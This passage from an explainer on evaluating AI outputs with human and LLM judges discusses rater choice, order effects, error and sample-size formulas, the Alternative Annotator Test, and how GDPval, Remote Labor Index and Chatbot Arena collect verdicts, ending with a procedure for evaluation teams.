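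The dataset includes more information about its raters than many others do. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of argument-quality datasets, found that they often included little information about who the raters were and that the raters lacked social diversity. Cooper and colleagues name every rater and keep each person's scores, so outsiders can use the scores to look for individual biases, but not to find a bias that all six share.

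The test also can't measure order effects, which influence professional philosophers' judgments of moral dilemmas. By default, raters saw critiques of the same position one after another, and the critiques in the test set had a fixed order. Someone who has just read the correct objection to premise 2 will more easily see why the objection to premise 1 fails. That may well make the rating more accurate, but there could also be contrast effects, and a shared order could have inflated the raters' agreement. Giving half of a new panel the critiques in reverse order would show how much the order matters.

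### Scoring models against the experts

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers already use it. For example, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used it to check whether training models to avoid risk had affected their conceptual reasoning.

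Newer models seem to match the experts better than GPT-5 did, but nobody has published how far their ratings were from the final average in the rating test. The original paper also reports a ranking error. This measures how often a model puts two critiques of the same position in the opposite order to Cooper, with more weight given to pairs that Cooper scored far apart. GPT-5's error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. In a later test, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8. The two tests used different sets of critiques, so the difference may not be entirely due to the models.

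According to Epoch AI, the current version scores each model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score about 85, because the human ratings contain errors. If those errors are unrelated to a critique's true quality, a maximum correlation of 0.85 implies that about 72% of the variation in the experts' scores (0.85²) reflects real differences between critiques. In August 2026, the best models were well below this ceiling. Claude Opus 5 led the researchers' combined index with 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of 91, but that index also includes tests of consistency and decision theory.

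Models may look worse on this dataset than they would on ordinary critiques. The researchers deliberately added model-written critiques on which their best LLM judges disagreed, and some to which the judges had wrongly given high ratings. This selection may partly explain a weakness described in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. Among critiques that the expert had scored 0.1 or lower, Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones.

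After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none of these weak critiques such a high score. It also ranked new critiques more like the expert did, even after someone had reworded them. The ratings must contain a consistent pattern, because a model can't learn to predict random noise. But the pattern could include Cooper's personal views as well as good judgement. If Cooper's score is the only standard, a model that gives the critique about freedom the other three raters' average of 0.73 is off by 0.38.

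## How to choose evaluators and set the order

The right evaluators depend on the question. A chatbot's advice on losing weight, for example, raises at least five questions that different people are in a position to answer: whether its calorie figures are correct, whether a dietitian would give the same advice, whether people enjoy reading it, whether it could harm someone with an eating disorder, and whether chatbots should encourage people to lose weight at all.

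| Kind of question | Who can judge | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Anyone with a reliable source, the skill to use it and enough time | Someone made a mistake |
| Professional quality | People who do that kind of work | A mistake, an unclear standard or a different professional outlook |
| Reader's taste | The intended readers | Readers like different things |
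| Safety | Specialists in the possible harm, with users to show how they would understand the advice | Some raters may have seen a danger that others missed |
| Contested value | Nobody can settle it, but a broad sample can show how opinion divides | People hold different values |

Checking a fact can take more skill than it seems to, which is probably why crowdworkers overrated fluent but inaccurate machine translations.

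A safety question often combines judgments that require different expertise. Anyone can check whether a reply says it comes from an AI, but judging whether the reply might discourage a suicidal person from seeking help requires clinical knowledge. A team that asks for these judgments separately can assign different raters to each.

When a judgment depends on contested values, a team should report how the evaluators split, because a majority vote would treat the smaller group as mistaken. Kraus and Kroll give the example of deciding whether a sentence expresses a religious opinion. Nearly everyone should agree that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is a statement of fact. A sentence that pities some suffering men and ends with "Bless them!" is harder to classify, and Kraus and Kroll expect the answers to vary with people's backgrounds.

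### Experts, users or models?

The best reason to use experts is that they notice errors other people miss. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare chatbot answers in their own fields. One dietitian objected that an answer for someone with diabetes should have warned about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it gave the person a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. A lay rater could easily miss both problems, and adding more lay raters might not help.

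But experts also judge things their training doesn't cover. A dietitian can confirm that a meal plan is sound without knowing whether a tired parent would understand or follow it. Experts may also share professional tastes that the audience doesn't have, as was perhaps true of the trained writers.

The main argument for asking the intended users is that the product is for them and only they can say whether it makes sense to them. But they can only report what they notice. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that evaluations based on preferences tend to reward answers that seem helpful, with much less pressure to be correct, honest or safe. Users are still worth including, but this is a reason to be careful about what to ask them.

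Users and experts also want different things from an answer. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked dietitians, maths teachers, lay users and five language models to write criteria for judging chatbot answers. For breakfast cereals, one dietitian set numerical limits, such as less than 20% of the recommended daily maximum for added sugar. Lay users cared more about plain explanations and clear layout. The models mostly restated the prompt's requirements. The study had only five experts and five users in each field, but neither group's criteria could have replaced the other's.

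LLM judges are cheap and fast, and on some questions they match experts more closely than crowdworkers do. Gemini did so on most questions about empathy, but it had trouble with dismissive replies. A team has to test an LLM judge on each question separately, because a good average can hide serious failures like this one.

### Why hiring experts doesn't solve the order problem

Evidence suggests that experts are not immune to order effects. Order changed philosophers' verdicts about as much as other academics', anchors influenced legal professionals, and asylum judges were less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. A team can therefore choose experts for what they know, but it still has to deal with order effects through the design of the study.

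This argument's weak point is that few studies have tested whether order affects experts' ratings of AI outputs. A lawyer checking whether a memo cites a real case has a clearer standard than a philosopher weighing a moral dilemma, so order may matter less. Experience also reduced the effect of the previous decision among asylum judges and loan officers. Mertens and colleagues ran the closest test on AI outputs when they switched from a fixed to a random order, but they had no lay group for comparison.

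Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found no sign of one plausible order effect on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Seeing strong models did not appear to make voters harsher on the next pair.

Giving each rater a separate random order takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if experts are less susceptible to order effects than other raters and a serious effect is unlikely. Collecting verdicts on every pair in both orders doubles the work, so a team could start with a sample of pairs and extend this to the rest only if many verdicts change with the order.

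### When more raters help

Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 5, and each answer has a correct score. A group's bias, b, is how far its average would be from the correct score with an unlimited number of raters. The standard deviation of individual scores is σ. If the raters' errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average of k raters is

error = b² + σ²/k

More raters shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The figures below are invented.

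| Raters | Bias | Standard deviation | Number | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 0.6 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.36 + 1.44/10 | 0.504 |
| Lay raters | 0.6 | 1.2 | 100 | 0.36 + 1.44/100 | 0.374 |
| Experts | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.01 + 1.00/3 | 0.343 |
| Lay raters with less bias | 0.1 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.01 + 1.44/10 | 0.154 |

When the lay raters' bias is 0.6, three experts beat any number of them, because even a million would leave an error of 0.36. When the bias is 0.1, ten lay raters easily beat three experts. The two groups break even at a bias of about 0.45. Experts are therefore worth the money when lay raters tend to make the same mistake, but hiring more lay raters may be the better choice when some rate too high and others too low.

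A team can't tell from the ratings alone how large the bias is. To estimate it, the team needs some answers with scores it trusts, such as 50 that specialists have checked carefully. The bias also depends on what the team wants to measure. If the team wants to know what the intended readers like, their average rating is the correct score, so as a group they have no bias by definition. Experts might then be the group with a bias of 0.6.

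Lay raters will still rank chatbots correctly if they add 0.6 to every score, but they may not if they add it only to the scores of long answers.

The formula also assumes that raters err independently. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the second term becomes σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With a correlation of 0.2, the error for the ten less biased lay raters rises from 0.154 to 0.413. They provide about as much information as 3.6 independent raters, and adding more raters with the same correlation can't raise that number above five. For three experts, the same correlation raises the error from 0.343 to 0.477.

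Raters' errors can be correlated because the same sentence misleads them all, because they had the same training, or because they all saw the outputs in the same order. Suppose order typically shifts a score by 0.5 points, in addition to the independent errors in the table. That adds 0.25 to the mean squared error if everyone sees the same order, but only 0.25/k if each of k raters has a separate random order.

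A poor choice of order can cancel the advantage of hiring experts. If the three experts shared an order, their error would be 0.593, compared with 0.529 for ten lay raters with a bias of 0.6 who each had a separate random order. If the experts also had separate orders, their error would fall to 0.427.

### How many ratings each item needs

Researchers often collect three to five ratings per item and keep the majority verdict. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology tested whether that many ratings are enough. They built a simulator based on five real datasets about toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensive language. They used it to generate ratings for two imaginary models, one slightly worse than the other, and see which combinations of item count and raters per item reliably revealed the difference.

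According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, reliable results that capture the range of opinion generally required more than ten raters per item. A total of about 1,000 ratings was often enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters. Many items with a few raters each worked better for testing how often a model matches the majority verdict, while fewer items with many raters each worked better for testing whether it reflects the full spread of opinion.

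These simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, although one person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this, using a dataset of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. It compared a model with a worse one that had 30% of its responses randomly altered. When accuracy was the metric, the smallest budget that revealed the difference between the two models rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. A thousand ratings therefore contain less information when they come from a few people than when they come from many.

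Altering responses at random may also make a difference easier to find with few items. A real model might fail only on questions about medicines, and a study with ten items could include no such questions, however many raters it had.

Other research favors more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating each on a set of documents than with two ratings each on half as many. A simple formula explains why. If quality varies between items with standard deviation τ, and the team averages k independent ratings on each of n items, then

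variance of a system's average score = τ²/n + σ²/(nk)

Suppose τ is 1, σ is 1.2 and the team can afford 1,000 ratings. The typical error in the system's average is about 0.05 points with one rating on each of 1,000 items, and about 0.11 with ten ratings on each of 100 items. More items are therefore better for comparing systems' average scores, but a team that needs a dependable verdict on each answer, or wants to know how people disagree, is better off with more raters per item.

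When each verdict matters, a pilot can show how many raters to use. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of models' drawings, used one with 30 drawings. If r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item, then the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.75 is

k = 3(1 − r)/r

This gives three raters when r is 0.5 and 12 when it is 0.2. For the psychiatrists' scores on boundaries, where a single rater's reliability was 0.087, it gives 32. An average from 32 psychiatrists would be stable but would still hide their disagreement about disclaimers. Rewriting the rubric would be cheaper and more useful than adding raters.

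### Testing whether a model can replace people

Szymanski and Ziems's study also shows where an LLM judge may differ from experts. The dietitians, the psychologists, ten lay users for each field and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to each of 25 prompts. The answers came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and appeared in random order.

| Who agreed | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
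| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay users more than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences, but they didn't test that explanation. The gap may also be less certain than it looks, because it may come from only four or five prompts in each field. All of GPT-4's agreement rates are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 prompts counted once.

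The written reasons are more informative. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while experts often wanted something short. One psychologist worried that too much information could cause needless anxiety in a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are more useful for deciding what a team should check than for predicting how well current models would do.

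Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a model can replace human raters. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated.

1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with everyone else. A tie counts for both.
3. Compare the share of items on which each did at least as well as the other. The model wins if it is ahead, or if it is behind by clearly less than a fixed allowance.
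4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three nurses and a model each mark 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Compared with one of the nurses, the model does at least as well on 80 answers and the nurse does at least as well on 85, so the model is five points behind. The model still wins if the allowance is 20 points, but not if it is 10, because chance could explain why the gap is below 10.

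The allowance reflects how much time and money a model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points for experts, 15 for other skilled raters and 10 for crowdworkers. A model can therefore pass while being worse than the people it replaces, by the widest margin when they are experts. This makes sense for sorting reviews but seems too generous for medical advice, where the harm from a mistake could outweigh the money saved on experts. Calderon and colleagues accept that a team can choose another value if it explains why.

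The size of the allowance strongly affects whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances on ten datasets. Four models from 2024 failed on nine of them when the allowance was below 5 points, but passed on nearly all ten when it was above 30. Results also varied within a dataset, where models passed on the colors of skin lesions in photographs but did poorly on their shapes.

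A judge that almost never finds fault can also pass the test. In one dataset, experts gave summaries the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test for consistency, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.12). Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight. A team testing a safety judge should also include plenty of unsafe answers, so that the judge can't pass by calling everything safe.

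### What major evaluations do

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Professionals in the occupation | Trained workers and subject experts | Anyone who visits the site |
| Verdicts | Three graders for each model output | Majority of three evaluators | One vote per comparison |
| Blind | Yes, though style may reveal the model | No, evaluators know which work is human | Yes, until the vote |
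| What raters see | The task and two or more unlabelled pieces of work | The brief, the human work as a reference and the AI's work | Two answers side by side |

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do every task three times and had three professionals grade each attempt. Grading takes about 2,000 hours of professional time per model, because there are 220 tasks and each comparison takes over an hour. The professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The paper's main text describes the blinding but not the order in which graders saw the work.

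Other researchers have used LLM judges on GDPval to save money. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and balanced the order in which outputs were presented. The model's verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). That rate looks as high as the agreement between professionals, but its margin of error is about 16 percentage points because there were so few comparisons.

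In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a logo or building a game. They asked evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it was at least as good as a professional's. They had tried a detailed rubric for each project but found that work could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

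Evaluators who see the human work as a reference learn what a good result looks like, but they also learn which work came from an AI, and knowing this can lower people's opinion of it. A separate blind comparison on some projects would show how much this affects the ratings.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because almost all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each independently passed a random 5% of projects would agree 90.5% of the time. The best agent in the original study succeeded on 2.5% of projects, while Anthropic reported a 41.3% success rate for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. More verdicts are probably close calls now, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex.

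Chatbot Arena lets visitors write their own prompts and vote for the better answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Chatbot Arena's creators found that the votes agree with expert judgement, and its rankings can adjust for length and formatting. But voters may be unable to check a medical or legal answer, and some may not read both answers. *RSI Arena* (2026), a similar but much smaller project, counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both.

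Companies can also choose which results the public sees. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. Because test scores are noisy, the highest of many is usually due partly to luck.

More votes can't correct an error that voters share. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Better models had probably raised people's expectations. However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

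Rankings can stay fairly stable while evaluators change what they mean by "bad". The solution is to keep some unchanged models in the evaluation and measure how verdicts on them shift. When Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to correct each model's results, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

### A procedure for an evaluation team

1. **Define the decision.** Write down what the ratings will decide, and separate questions of fact, professional quality, taste, safety and values.
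2. **Write the criteria before anyone sees the outputs.** In Szymanski and colleagues' study of criteria, experts, users and models all drifted towards features that the outputs already had once they had read them. Experts should write a first version from the task alone, then add what they missed after reading some outputs. Keep both versions.
3. **Choose raters for each question.** Test them on items like the real ones, and ask for their reasons before rejecting anyone.
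4. **Run a pilot.** Have experts and a cheaper group rate the same 30 to 50 outputs, including some with known errors. Show half of each group the outputs in reverse order. This gives a rough estimate of each group's bias, spread and order effects.
5. **Set the numbers.** Use more items to compare systems, and more raters per item when individual verdicts matter.
6. **Control what raters see.** Hide model names, automatic scores and other people's verdicts. Give each rater a separate random order, and show each system equally often on each side. If raters need to see an LLM judge's comments, record their own verdicts first.
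7. **Check for drift.** Hide some repeated items in the series, and include the same reference outputs in every round.
8. **Test any LLM judge before relying on it.** Test it on each question, in both orders, with enough bad answers to show whether it catches them.
9. **Publish the details.** Report how many raters took part, how the team recruited, trained and paid them, and what qualified them. Include the instructions, the number of ratings per item, how the team set the order and what raters knew about the source of each output. Release individual scores with an anonymous code for each rater and the position of each item, so that other researchers can look for harsh raters, shared errors and order effects.
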